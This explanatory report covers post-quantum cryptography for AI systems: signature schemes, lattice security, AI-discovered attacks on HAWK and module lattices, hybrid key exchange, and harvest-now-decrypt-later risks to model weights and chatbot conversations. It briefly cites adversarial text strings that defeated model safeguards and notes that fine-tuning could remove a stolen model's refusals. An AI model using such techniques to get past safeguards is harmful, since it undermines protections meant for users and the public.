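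A Merkle tree joins many one-time keys under a single public key. With eight keys, the signer hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values, then two, and finally one, the root, which is the public key. To show that key 3 belongs to the tree, the signer supplies three hashes: key 4's, the one covering keys 1 and 2, and the one covering keys 5 to 8. The verifier combines them with key 3 and checks that the result is the root. In a tree with about a million keys, the signer needs to supply only 20 hashes to show that a key belongs.

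LMS and XMSS work this way, though they hash slightly differently. Both are stateful, meaning the signer has to keep track of which one-time keys it has used. Using one twice can allow forgeries, as Encryption Consulting points out, so restoring a signing machine from an old backup can be dangerous.

SLH-DSA avoids this record-keeping by having an enormous number of keys. NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* describes one version, SLH-DSA-128s, which has seven layers of trees. Each tree has 512 one-time keys, and each key signs the root of a tree in the layer below. The keys in the bottom layer instead sign 2⁶³ further keys, which stay safe even if each signs a few messages. The signer uses the message's hash to choose one of these almost at random, so heavy reuse is extremely unlikely. The signer stores none of the trees and uses a short seed to regenerate those on the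 path to the chosen key.

The drawbacks are the 7,856-byte signature and the amount of hashing needed to produce it. NIST gives 2.2 million hash calls per signature, which take about 0.2 seconds on a 3.1 GHz Intel processor. Verifying takes only about 2,000 hash calls by a rough count, because the verifier follows one path instead of rebuilding seven trees.

*Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposes six versions of SLH-DSA with smaller signatures and faster verification. Each key is limited to 2²⁴ signatures, or nearly 17 million, which is far more than a chip maker is likely to need for firmware.

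### Sizes and speeds

The times below are rough figures for one core of a desktop or server processor at about 3 GHz. They vary with the software, and the small security processor in a GPU would be much slower. The times for ML-KEM and ML-DSA come from the designers' published benchmarks for Kyber and Dilithium. The LMS and XMSS entries are for keys that can sign about a million messages.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature or ciphertext (bytes) | Approximate speed |
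|---|---|---|---|
| **Key establishment** | | | |
| X25519 (elliptic curve) | 32 | 32 | Under 0.1 ms |
| P-384 (elliptic curve) | 97 | 97 | Up to about 1 ms |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 | 0.02 ms |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 1,568 | 0.03 ms |
| HQC, similar strength to ML-KEM-768 | About 4,500 | About 9,000 | Slower than ML-KEM |
| **Signatures** | | | |
| ECDSA on P-384 | 97 | 96 | Up to about 1 ms |
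| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | Slightly faster than ML-DSA-87 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Sign 0.2 ms, verify 0.1 ms |
| FN-DSA-1024 | 1,793 | 1,280 | Sign 0.3 ms, verify under 0.1 ms |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Sign 200 ms, verify under 1 ms |
| LMS | 56 | 1,772 | Verify about 1 ms |
| XMSS | 68 | 2,820 | Verify about 1 ms |

The FN-DSA sizes are from Project Eleven's *FN-DSA* and could still change before NIST publishes the standard. PQShield (2026) also found ML-KEM faster than traditional schemes in an evaluation for CRYPTREC, the Japanese government's cryptography programme, but warned that ML-KEM's larger keys and ciphertexts could cause problems on devices with little memory.

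### Which scheme for which task

Hash-based signatures suit firmware. A chip may have to rely on the same public key for its whole life, so it makes sense to choose the scheme with the fewest mathematical assumptions. The maker signs rarely and can wait 0.2 seconds for a signature, while the chip only has to verify. LMS has smaller signatures than SLH-DSA-128s but requires the maker to keep a reliable record of used keys. ML-DSA also works if the maker is willing to rely on lattice assumptions for the life of the chip.

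Attestation is harder because the chip itself has to sign, possibly every time a customer asks. ML-DSA is the natural choice, but its keys and signatures are much larger. The public keys and signatures in the H100's five certificates, plus the signature on the report, total about 1,060 bytes with P-384 and about 40,700 with ML-DSA-87. A data-centre network can send 40,700 bytes in a fraction of a millisecond, but they may not fit into the buffers of a small security processor. FN-DSA-1024 would reduce the total to about 16,600 bytes, and a maker could avoid the floating-point problem by using FN-DSA only for the certificates it signs in its own facilities.

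ML-KEM suits both setting up the session between CPU and GPU and sending a remote machine the key that decrypts a model's weights. Each needs only one key exchange, and the two kilobytes ML-KEM adds are negligible next to the weights. Many systems combine ML-KEM with X25519 in a hybrid scheme, so an attacker has to break both.

Signature size hardly matters for signed models, because even an SLH-DSA signature is tiny compared with the weight files. The publisher can choose between ML-DSA's speed and SLH-DSA's simpler assumptions. Hardware licences are more like firmware, because the chip only verifies them, but SLH-DSA-128s would be slow for an issuer that renews licences for millions of chips every day. At 0.2 seconds each, a million signatures would take one processor core more than two days, compared with a few minutes for ML-DSA-87.

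## How far can lattice cryptography be trusted?

Nobody has publicly shown a practical attack on ML-KEM or ML-DSA, with or without a quantum computer. By most estimates, the best known attacks take about as much work as searching for an AES key. But two AI-generated results from 2026 have made cryptographers less sure of the underlying mathematics. The first ruined HAWK, a candidate signature scheme based on lattices. The second is a quantum algorithm that exploits the repeating pattern in structured lattices like those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is useless against the key sizes in use, but cryptographers expect it to improve. ML-KEM is still a far better choice than RSA or elliptic curves alone, though data that must stay secret for decades would be safer with a second scheme based on different mathematics.

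### Grounds for confidence

In 2005, Regev proved that learning with errors is at least as hard as some older lattice problems, such as estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector. Anyone who can solve random instances of learning with errors could use a quantum computer to solve those older problems on every lattice, even the hardest. Factoring has no such guarantee. Half of all whole numbers are even, which makes one factor obvious, so RSA software has to choose its numbers carefully.

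However, the proof gives little assurance about real keys. Turning an attack on learning with errors into a solution to the older problems takes so much extra computation that the proof rules out almost no attacks at practical sizes. ML-KEM's errors are also smaller than the proof requires. A similar proof for structured lattices assumes that problems on lattices with the same repeating pattern are hard, so it guarantees nothing if they turn out to be easy.

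Confidence in lattice cryptography comes mostly from failed attacks. The best attacks use sieving. The attacker fills a huge memory with lattice vectors, subtracts nearby vectors from each other to get shorter ones, and repeats. On an ordinary computer this takes about 2^(0.292*d*) steps in *d* dimensions. *Quantum Sieving Breakthrough* (2025) describes a quantum sieve that combines vectors in threes to save memory, and lowers the exponent for this kind of sieve from 0.3098*d* to 0.2846*d*. The fastest sieves combine vectors in pairs. Attacking ML-KEM-768 requires sieving in about 625 dimensions, where the new method is about 2¹⁶ times faster than the previous one but would still take 2¹⁷⁸ steps.

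In their third-round submission to NIST, Kyber's designers estimated how much computation it would take to attack each version with ordinary computers. The table compares their estimates with the AES key searches that NIST uses as benchmarks.

| Version | Blocks of 256 secret numbers | Gates for best attack | Gates for AES search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2 | 2¹⁵¹ | 2¹⁴³ (AES-128) |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 2²¹⁵ | 2²⁰⁷ (AES-192) |
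| ML-KEM-1024 | 4 | 2²⁸⁷ | 2²⁷² (AES-256) |

Attacking even the smallest version would need about 2⁹⁴ bits of memory, or roughly 2.5 quadrillion one-terabyte drives. The gate counts are uncertain. In 2022, the Israeli military's cryptography centre, MATZOV, published an attack that seemed to lower the counts for all three versions below the AES figures. A year later, Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles showed that a statistical assumption behind attacks of this type fails in the relevant cases. Neither result brought an attack close to being practical.

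### Earlier breaks and false alarms

A scheme can survive for years and still be insecure. SIKE, which used maps between elliptic curves instead of lattices, had lasted through three rounds of NIST's competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a laptop. Their attack relied on a 1997 theorem that cryptographers had overlooked. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, said that every round so far had eliminated at least one algorithm because of newly found flaws (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*).

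Some claimed attacks on lattice cryptography have also turned out to be wrong. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Chen (2024) claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors when the modulus is large enough compared with the errors. By Regev's proof, the algorithm would also have solved hard problems on all lattices. Eight days later, two researchers independently found a mistake in its ninth step, and Chen withdrew the claim. A supposed break of ML-KEM followed in May 2026. According to *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026), the attack computed a quantity that was the same for every secret key, so the result couldn't reveal the key.

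More serious attempts have focused on the dihedral coset problem. Regev showed that an efficient solution to it would also give an efficient way to solve lattice problems. In Shor's algorithm, the quantum register holds a long series of equally spaced numbers, and the Fourier transform reveals the spacing. In the dihedral coset problem, each sample holds only two numbers, *x* and *x* + *s*, with a different *x* every time. One sample reveals very little about *s*, and nobody knows an efficient way to combine many of them.

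- Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A Quasi-polynomial Time Algorithm for the Extrapolated Dihedral Coset Problem*, solved a related problem for moduli that are powers of two. Their method needs far more samples than an ML-KEM key provides, and ML-KEM's modulus, 3,329, is prime.
- Wen and Zheng (2026), in *Module Learning With Errors and Structured Extrapolated Dihedral Cosets*, proved that the problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA is exactly as hard as a structured version of the coset problem. This gives attackers a more precise target but no attack.
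- Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, claimed to solve the original problem, which would break learning with errors even without the repeating pattern. In August, *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM’s Foundation a New Quantum* (2026) described the claim as unverified and its proofs as sketches.

### The symmetry that ruined HAWK

HAWK hides a simple lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. The public key describes this grid in an unfamiliar way, and the secret key translates that description back into the simple one. An attacker has to find the translation, a task called the lattice isomorphism problem.

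A symmetry of a lattice moves its points but leaves the lattice as a whole unchanged. On a grid, for example, swapping the two coordinates sends (3, 5) to (5, 3). The points that stay put, such as (2, 2), all lie on one line, so an attacker who knows this symmetry might be able to search a line instead of a plane. In higher dimensions, a suitable symmetry can likewise halve the number of dimensions to search. The computation needed for lattice attacks grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension roughly halves the exponent.

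Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice would help an attacker, but not whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry, and Anthropic published the resulting attack in July 2026. Anthropic reports that the attack reduces the expected number of operations to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version that the designers published as a challenge. Attacks on the full-size versions are still impractical, but restoring their original strength would require doubling the key size, and HAWK's main attraction was its small keys and signatures.

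The search took about 60 hours and cost around $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert in lattice cryptography. One of the model's agents judged the crucial idea infeasible before a second agent made it work.

The attack doesn't carry over to FN-DSA, which relies on a different problem. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, is more worried that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, since the model applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green argues that too few people have studied public-key problems, especially newer ones based on lattices and codes, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. If so, decades without a successful attack are weaker evidence of security than they seem, and a scheme deserves more trust after it withstands a thorough AI search for attacks.

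### Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, produced with unreleased Claude models. The main paper presents a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, the structured lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on.

The degree *n* (the size of each repeating block) and the rank *k* (the number of blocks) determine the size of a module lattice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as *n*^(poly(*k*)·log *n*), where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. The group consists of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, several of whom had received drafts two weeks earlier.

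If *k* stays fixed, this running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial in *n* but much more slowly than an exponential. The exponent of a sieving attack is proportional to *n*, so it quadruples when *n* goes from 256 to 1,024. The exponent of the new attack grows with (log *n*)², so it rises by only 56%, from 64 to 100 units. Using larger blocks would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had thought.

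ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep *n* at 256 and get stronger by raising *k*, which is in the exponent of the new attack's operation count. Each unit in that exponent also adds a great deal of computation. For the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the review group found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. By comparison, sieving takes about 2¹⁵¹ gates for ML-KEM-512, and Shor's algorithm breaks a 256-bit elliptic curve with about 2²⁶ Toffoli gates.

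FN-DSA has less of this protection, because its stronger version doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024. Ryan, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, says the results could affect the security analysis of FN-DSA, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but that the attack needs degrees far larger than any of the three use.

Cryptographers already had reasons to distrust this kind of structure. In 2014, researchers at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ disclosed that they had abandoned Soliloquy, their lattice scheme, after finding a quantum attack that exploited its structure. Later attacks of the same type worked mainly on lattices of rank 1, so many cryptographers found ML-KEM's higher rank reassuring. The new algorithm makes it less so. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues had been more cautious and built NTRU Prime, another lattice scheme, on a ring chosen to have fewer exploitable symmetries.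 As the review group describes it, the new algorithm doesn't cover that ring.

### What happened to unstructured lattices

Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which FrodoKEM uses. The company also told the review group that it had found no better quantum attacks on mainstream unstructured schemes and no better ordinary attacks on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. The group considers this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. The strength of that evidence depends on how extensively the models searched for attacks, which is one reason the group wants AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent.

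Other research has made small theoretical gains with ordinary computers. Some of it uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held belief that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The Cryptography Incident Review Group notes that recent attacks apply the refutation to structured lattices and run in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks are separate from Anthropic's algorithm.

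*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves some versions of learning with errors, an unstructured lattice problem, in time 2^Θ(*n*/ln ln *n*), where *n* is the number of unknowns. The divisor ln ln *n* is about 1.9 for 768 unknowns and 2.6 for a million, so the advantage over an exponential attack grows extremely slowly. Hu's analysis assumes independent random coefficients and doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM.

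### Reactions

Nobody in the debate has called for a return to RSA or elliptic curves. The review group recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography, because a delay would leave people relying on systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break. It expects the new attack to improve soon, and sees the main question as whether those improvements will make real systems easier to break. It advises choosing the highest security level an application can support.

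Ryan recommends leaving systems that already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA unchanged for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run but still ranks the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available. NIST also stands by both standards. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the NSA has not announced any plan to drop ML-KEM.

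Cryptographers emphasize different things about Anthropic's cryptography result. Nadim Kobeissi calls it "very significant", and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT says it won't threaten today's encryption (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*). Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, sees no immediate threat but warns against dismissing the result. Ben-Sasson co-founded StarkWare, whose proof systems rely on hash functions, and so has some stake in alternatives to lattices.

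These positions are compatible. A new attack that needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations is no reason to replace keys immediately, but it makes a future break of structured lattices more plausible. That matters most for encrypted traffic that someone can record now and that must stay secret for decades.

### How a hybrid works

A hybrid scheme limits the damage if one algorithm fails. In a hybrid key exchange that combines ML-KEM with X25519, an elliptic-curve method, the two parties obtain a secret from each and hash both secrets together to get the final key. An attacker who has broken only one method still lacks the other secret and can't compute the key.

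The rule for merging the secrets is called a combiner, and a careless one can let an attacker create related keys, which are unsafe in some protocols. Suppose the parties XOR the two secrets, flipping the bits of one wherever the other has a 1. An attacker who had broken ML-KEM could replace its ciphertext with one that carries a different secret. The attacker wouldn't know the resulting key, but would know exactly which of its bits differed from the original. Careful combiners also hash the exchanged messages, so any change to a message produces an unrelated key.

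In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real browser connections, always pairing it with X25519. Researchers broke SIKE three years later, but anyone who had recorded those connections still had to break X25519 to read them.

### Choosing the second algorithm

X25519 is usually paired with ML-KEM because it needs little computation and is well tested. The pairing protects against attacks on ML-KEM that run on ordinary computers, and against many programming errors in new ML-KEM software. It does not protect against the kind of quantum attack Anthropic published, because a quantum computer large enough to break ML-KEM that way would already be able to break X25519. Protecting against such an attack requires a second algorithm that also resists quantum computers, but for different mathematical reasons than ML-KEM.

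| Key exchange | Bytes exchanged | If ordinary computers can break ML-KEM | If quantum computers can break structured lattices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 alone | 2,272 | Broken | Broken |
| With X25519 | 2,336 | Safe until a CRQC exists | Broken |
| With HQC | About 15,800 | Safe unless HQC also fails | Safe unless HQC also fails |
| With FrodoKEM | Over 32,000 | Safe if the attack needs the repeating pattern | Safe if FrodoKEM holds |

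None of the quantum-resistant partners is ideal. HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, but it also uses a repeating pattern to keep its keys small, so an attack that exploits such patterns might conceivably affect both. FrodoKEM has no such pattern but still relies on learning with errors. Classic McEliece, which descends from a code-based scheme of 1978, avoids both problems, but its public keys are at least 260 kilobytes. It would suit two parties who can exchange public keys in advance and reuse them.

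Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses that they have not published, which makes it less certain that X25519 adds security to a hybrid with ML-KEM. If the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the hybrid might be little stronger than ML-KEM alone, though it would be no weaker. Google seems to think the hybrid is still worthwhile. According to Johnson, Google told website operators in the same announcement to move their keys off the P-256 curve and to adopt hybrid ML-KEM.

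Hybrid signatures are simpler because the signer produces two signatures and the verifier checks both. The verifier must reject a message if either signature is missing or invalid. Otherwise, a forger who can break one scheme could leave out the other signature. An ML-DSA-87 signature and an SLH-DSA-128s signature together take up 12,483 bytes. The case for hybrids is weaker for signatures, since a later break doesn't expose old secrets and a system that can change its keys can switch algorithms in time. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, so adding a lattice scheme does little for its security.

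### Why agencies disagree

In its guidance for classified and military networks, the NSA says it is confident in ML-KEM on its own and doesn't require hybrids for security. The UK's NCSC has accepted hybrids as an interim measure but prefers to end up with a single post-quantum algorithm. A hybrid needs more code, which leaves more room for mistakes, and different products may support different combinations. Its users also have to migrate a second time when they remove the old algorithm.

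The French and German agencies, ANSSI and BSI, have argued in their guidance that lattice schemes are too new to be used alone. Both have called for hybrids during the transition but exempt hash-based signatures, whose security they consider well understood. NIST permits lattice schemes either alone or in hybrids. Its final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), covers hybrids for both key establishment and signatures. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the report confirms a route for hybrid key exchange through FIPS 140, the US government's testing scheme for cryptographic products.

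Whether to add a second algorithm to ML-KEM depends on whether an error in the extra code is more likely than a break in the lattice mathematics. Complexity is a weak argument against adding X25519, because nearly every product that connects to the internet already contains the code, and the extra 64 bytes are negligible. It is a stronger argument against HQC, whose standard isn't finished and whose software has had much less testing. But a mistake in HQC's arithmetic wouldn't expose a key that ML-KEM also protects, as long as the combiner is sound and the error doesn't leak other data from memory. For secrets that must survive a quantum attack decades from now, adding HQC is a smaller risk than depending on structured lattices alone.

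## Which AI secrets can be recorded now and decrypted later, and what protects them?

The AI secrets most at risk from "harvest now, decrypt later" are those that stay sensitive for decades, such as people's conversations with chatbots and the weights of models that could help someone make a weapon. Most other weights will probably lose their value before anyone can decrypt them.

Agreeing on keys with ML-KEM, usually alongside X25519, protects against later decryption, and most web browsers already support this. But the session that carries weights from a CPU to an NVIDIA GPU probably still uses only an elliptic curve to agree on keys.

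### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who co-wrote the Global Risk Institute's survey of quantum experts, reduced the problem to three lengths of time:

- *x* is how long the data must stay secret.
- *y* is how long the owner needs to switch to post-quantum cryptography.
- *z* is how long it will take until a CRQC exists.

The data are at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*. Suppose a company needs three years to switch and its data must stay secret for ten. Data it sends just before it finishes switching must stay secret until 13 years from now. If a CRQC exists in nine years, an attacker who recorded that data can read it four years too early.

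If *x* alone is greater than *z*, some at-risk traffic has already been sent, and switching today would not protect it. For example, data that crossed the internet in 2022 and must stay secret for ten years are at risk if a CRQC appears before 2032.

The least certain of the three numbers is *z*. Forecasts for a CRQC range from about 2030 to after 2040, but the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have found and not published could bring the date forward. Valsorda infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that these weaknesses affect 256-bit curves. If so, recorded connections that relied on those curves might become readable much sooner than expected.

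Valsorda's main evidence is that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 but did not tell them to look for RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might look the same without a new attack. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that was two days before the companies confirmed their discoveries.

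### How long AI secrets stay sensitive

The table applies the inequality to five kinds of secret and shows when the traffic at risk was or will be sent. It assumes that the secrets' owners finish switching at the end of 2029. The lifetimes are rough assumptions.

| Secret | Assumed lifetime | CRQC at end of 2030 | CRQC at end of 2035 | CRQC at end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, for their commercial value | 2 years | 2029 | None | None |
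| Training methods | 5 years | 2026–2029 | None | None |
| Security research | 10 years | 2021–2029 | 2026–2029 | None |
| Weights with lasting potential for misuse | 20 years | All before 2030 | All before 2030 | 2021–2029 |
| User conversations | 50 years | All before 2030 | All before 2030 | All before 2030 |

Two years is a reasonable guess for how long commercial weights need to stay secret, because competitors catch up quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Sixteen months later, Meta let anyone download Llama 3.1 405B, which did about as well on most benchmarks.

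Training methods include the mix of data a company uses and the way it runs reinforcement learning. They last longer than a single model because companies reuse them, but competitors can rediscover them or hire the people who know them.

How long security research stays useful to an attacker varies widely. A software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once users install the fix, often within months. A flaw in a chip's read-only memory stays useful for as long as the chip is in service.

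Conversations are the clearest case for concern. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal problems and political views. If this information leaks, it can harm them for the rest of their lives, because it can't be replaced the way a stolen password can.

The 20-year figure for dangerous weights is the most debatable. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would still be dangerous after it became commercially obsolete, because the biology wouldn't change, and a thief could remove its refusals with a little extra training. But if anyone can download an equally capable model three years later, the stolen one adds almost no danger. The 20-year figure therefore assumes that companies and governments keep every such model restricted for that long, which seems doubtful given how quickly open models caught up with GPT-4.

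### Do most weights age too fast to matter?

Most model weights stolen in encrypted form today will probably have lost their value by the time a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) can decrypt them. The cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to Epoch AI research cited by VentureBeat. At that rate, a frontier model in five years will cost about 80 times as much to train as one today. A government that could afford a CRQC could easily train a model as good as today's. It could also get current weights much sooner by hacking a server or bribing an employee.

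Old weights can still be useful for attacking newer models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of open-weight models often worked on ChatGPT and other closed models too. Weights can also contain private text that the model memorised in training.

The argument that model weights will lose their value before anyone can decrypt them also assumes that decryption is a long way off. If an ordinary computer can already break 256-bit elliptic curves, an attacker could read this year's weights while they are still valuable. Adding ML-KEM to a weight transfer creates almost no overhead, so a developer has little reason to take that risk.

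### What an attacker has to record

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, occupies one terabyte. It fits on a single consumer hard drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

Finding it among all the other traffic is harder. A busy 400-gigabit-per-second link between data centres carries about 4.3 petabytes a day, more than four thousand times as much. Encryption hides a connection's contents but not its endpoints or size, so an attacker would probably store only large transfers between an AI company's known addresses.

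Decrypting recorded traffic takes much more effort than storing it. Modern TLS normally creates new keys for every connection, so an attacker has to run Shor's algorithm separately for each one. Google's estimate for a 256-bit curve is roughly 20 minutes per run, so one quantum computer could break about 70 connections a day. If a developer split a model across 1,000 connections, that computer would take about two weeks to decrypt all of it.

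Decryption speed also limits mass surveillance. A billion chatbot conversations of 1,000 words each would fill only about six terabytes, but one quantum computer could break just 26,000 connections a year. The attacker would have to target particular people or find connections that carry many users' conversations together, such as those between an AI company's own servers and the network that delivers its website.

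### Is anyone doing this?

In October 2026, the NSA (2026) said that adversaries "are already employing" the strategy of recording encrypted data now to decrypt it later. The announcement doesn't name an adversary or describe a case. Sabin reported that the agency repeated the warning on 2 December.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no one is collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. According to The Quantum Insider's *What Is “Harvest Now, Decrypt Later” and Why Should You Care?*, copying encrypted data leaves no immediate sign of compromise, and victims may have no record of the interception by the time someone decrypts the data.

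There is good evidence that some governments can intercept and store this kind of data. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped the private links between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's. Google did not yet encrypt all the traffic on its links. Other leaked documents set out rules that let the NSA keep encrypted messages for as long as they might be useful for codebreaking.

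Old messages can also be worth decrypting years later. QNu Labs (2026), which sells quantum-security products, cites Venona, a US project that ran from 1943 to 1980. Analysts were still reading wartime Soviet messages decades after they were sent, and the messages exposed spies in the Manhattan Project. Venona succeeded because the Soviets had reused key material, so it isn't evidence of when today's encryption will fail. But it shows that a government may store and study encrypted messages for decades without knowing whether it will ever be able to read them.

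None of this shows that anyone is recording AI companies' traffic, though it would be a natural target for a government that already taps cables.

### A hybrid handshake in TLS

Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, define three hybrid combinations for the web. The usual one, X25519MLKEM768, works like this:

1. The browser creates a temporary key pair for each algorithm and sends both public keys in its opening message. The X25519 key takes up 32 bytes and the ML-KEM-768 key 1,184.
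2. The server creates its own X25519 key pair and combines its private key with the browser's public key to get a 32-byte secret.
3. The server also uses the browser's ML-KEM key to produce another 32-byte secret and a 1,088-byte ciphertext that contains it in encrypted form.
4. The server replies with its X25519 public key and the ciphertext, 1,120 bytes in total.
5. The browser computes the same two secrets. Both sides join them into one 64-byte value and hash it, along with the messages so far, to get the keys for encrypting the traffic.
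6. The server sends its certificate and signs the handshake, which proves its identity to the browser.

Both sides then delete their temporary private keys, so a later theft from either machine wouldn't expose the recorded traffic.

The ML-KEM part adds 2,272 bytes in total. The browser's opening message usually no longer fits in one network packet, and some older equipment mishandled the split messages when browsers first introduced the change.

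The certificate can still use ECDSA or RSA without exposing recorded traffic, because its signature has to be secure only during the handshake.

Another of the three combinations, SecP384r1MLKEM1024, uses P-384 and a larger version of ML-KEM, for 3,330 bytes in total. The NSA's December advisory tells operators who need a hybrid to follow this standard. Valsorda takes this as a sign of urgency, because the agency had previously discouraged hybrids.

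A connection uses hybrid key exchange only if both sides support it. Otherwise, the two sides usually fall back to X25519 alone, with no warning to the user. A developer who sends weights between machines should therefore set both ends to refuse connections that don't use ML-KEM.

### How much traffic is protected

Client support rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026, according to measurements by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. *Let's stay encrypted* (Westerbaan, 2026) lists some of the software that turned on X25519MLKEM768 by default in 2025, including the widely used OpenSSL library and Apple's operating systems.

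Servers lag behind in adopting post-quantum key exchange. Westerbaan cites a count by Jan Schaumann in which 41% of the top million websites supported it in February 2026, up from 28% in March 2025.

Even this count can include traffic that is unprotected for part of its route. Many websites use a content delivery network, whose servers sit between visitors and the site's own machines, called origin servers. A visitor may have a hybrid connection to the network while the network uses X25519 alone to reach the origin. Cloudflare scans its customers' origin servers daily and reports their support for post-quantum encryption separately in Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*. Customers have also been able to check their own traffic since September 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026).

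Cloudflare (2026) now plans to be fully post-quantum in 2027, two years earlier than it had planned.

AI companies' public websites benefit from this work. A Cloudflare outage in November 2025 took down ChatGPT and Claude, so both services were using its network at the time. Cloudflare has turned on hybrid key exchange for every domain it serves. If the two services still use Cloudflare, a conversation in an up-to-date browser is protected at least as far as Cloudflare's servers. Beyond those servers, protection depends on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own systems, which the companies plan to migrate in the first half of 2027.

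### Following the weights to the GPU

Weights, their keys and users' conversations cross several links, and these are not equally well protected.

| Link | Who could record it | Protection in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User to AI service | Internet providers, states that tap cables | Hybrid where both sides support it |
| Key service to virtual machine | Data-centre operator, states that tap cables | Hybrid possible through software updates; some services still wrap keys with RSA |
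| CPU to GPU | Data-centre operator | Probably an elliptic curve alone |
| GPU to GPU | Data-centre operator | Unencrypted on Hopper; encrypted on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, key exchange not confirmed as post-quantum |
| Data centre to data centre | States that tap cables | Post-quantum on Google's internal network; hybrid products available to others |

**Key release.** The link that carries the weights' AES key is the most important one to protect. It runs in software that the developer or cloud provider can update. Amazon added ML-KEM to TLS connections to its key-management service in 2025, but the customer's software must support it too.

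Some key services also encrypt the key they send, using a public key that the isolated virtual machine generated. Azure Key Vault, at least until 2025, offered only RSA-based methods for this. If the message travels inside a hybrid TLS connection, someone recording the traffic can't reach the RSA layer. But if the TLS connection ends at a server outside the virtual machine, that server's operator can copy the RSA-encrypted key and factor the modulus later.

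Replacing RSA with ML-KEM here takes an extra step because an attestation report from an AMD or Intel processor has only 64 bytes for the virtual machine's own data, and an ML-KEM-768 public key is 1,184 bytes. The virtual machine can put a hash of the public key in the report and send the public key separately. The report's signature also has to resist forgery, but only until the service releases the key.

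On Hopper GPUs, encrypted weights travel from the CPU to the GPU through a buffer in ordinary memory, which the operator's software can read. The operator can therefore record the encrypted weights and the Diffie-Hellman exchange without attaching a probe to the hardware.

A single key exchange can protect a lot of data. NVIDIA's operations guide tells users to keep the driver in "persistence mode". Otherwise, the driver shuts down when the GPU is idle and destroys the session's keys, and the GPU has to be reset before it can start a new session. With persistence mode on, a session might last for weeks.

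SPDM, the protocol behind the session, has supported ML-KEM since version 1.4, which the industry body DMTF published in 2025. To use it, NVIDIA would have to update the driver and the GPU's firmware. The session's keys are temporary, so this change wouldn't depend on the keys fused into the chip. NVIDIA does not appear to have announced such an update for Hopper or Blackwell.

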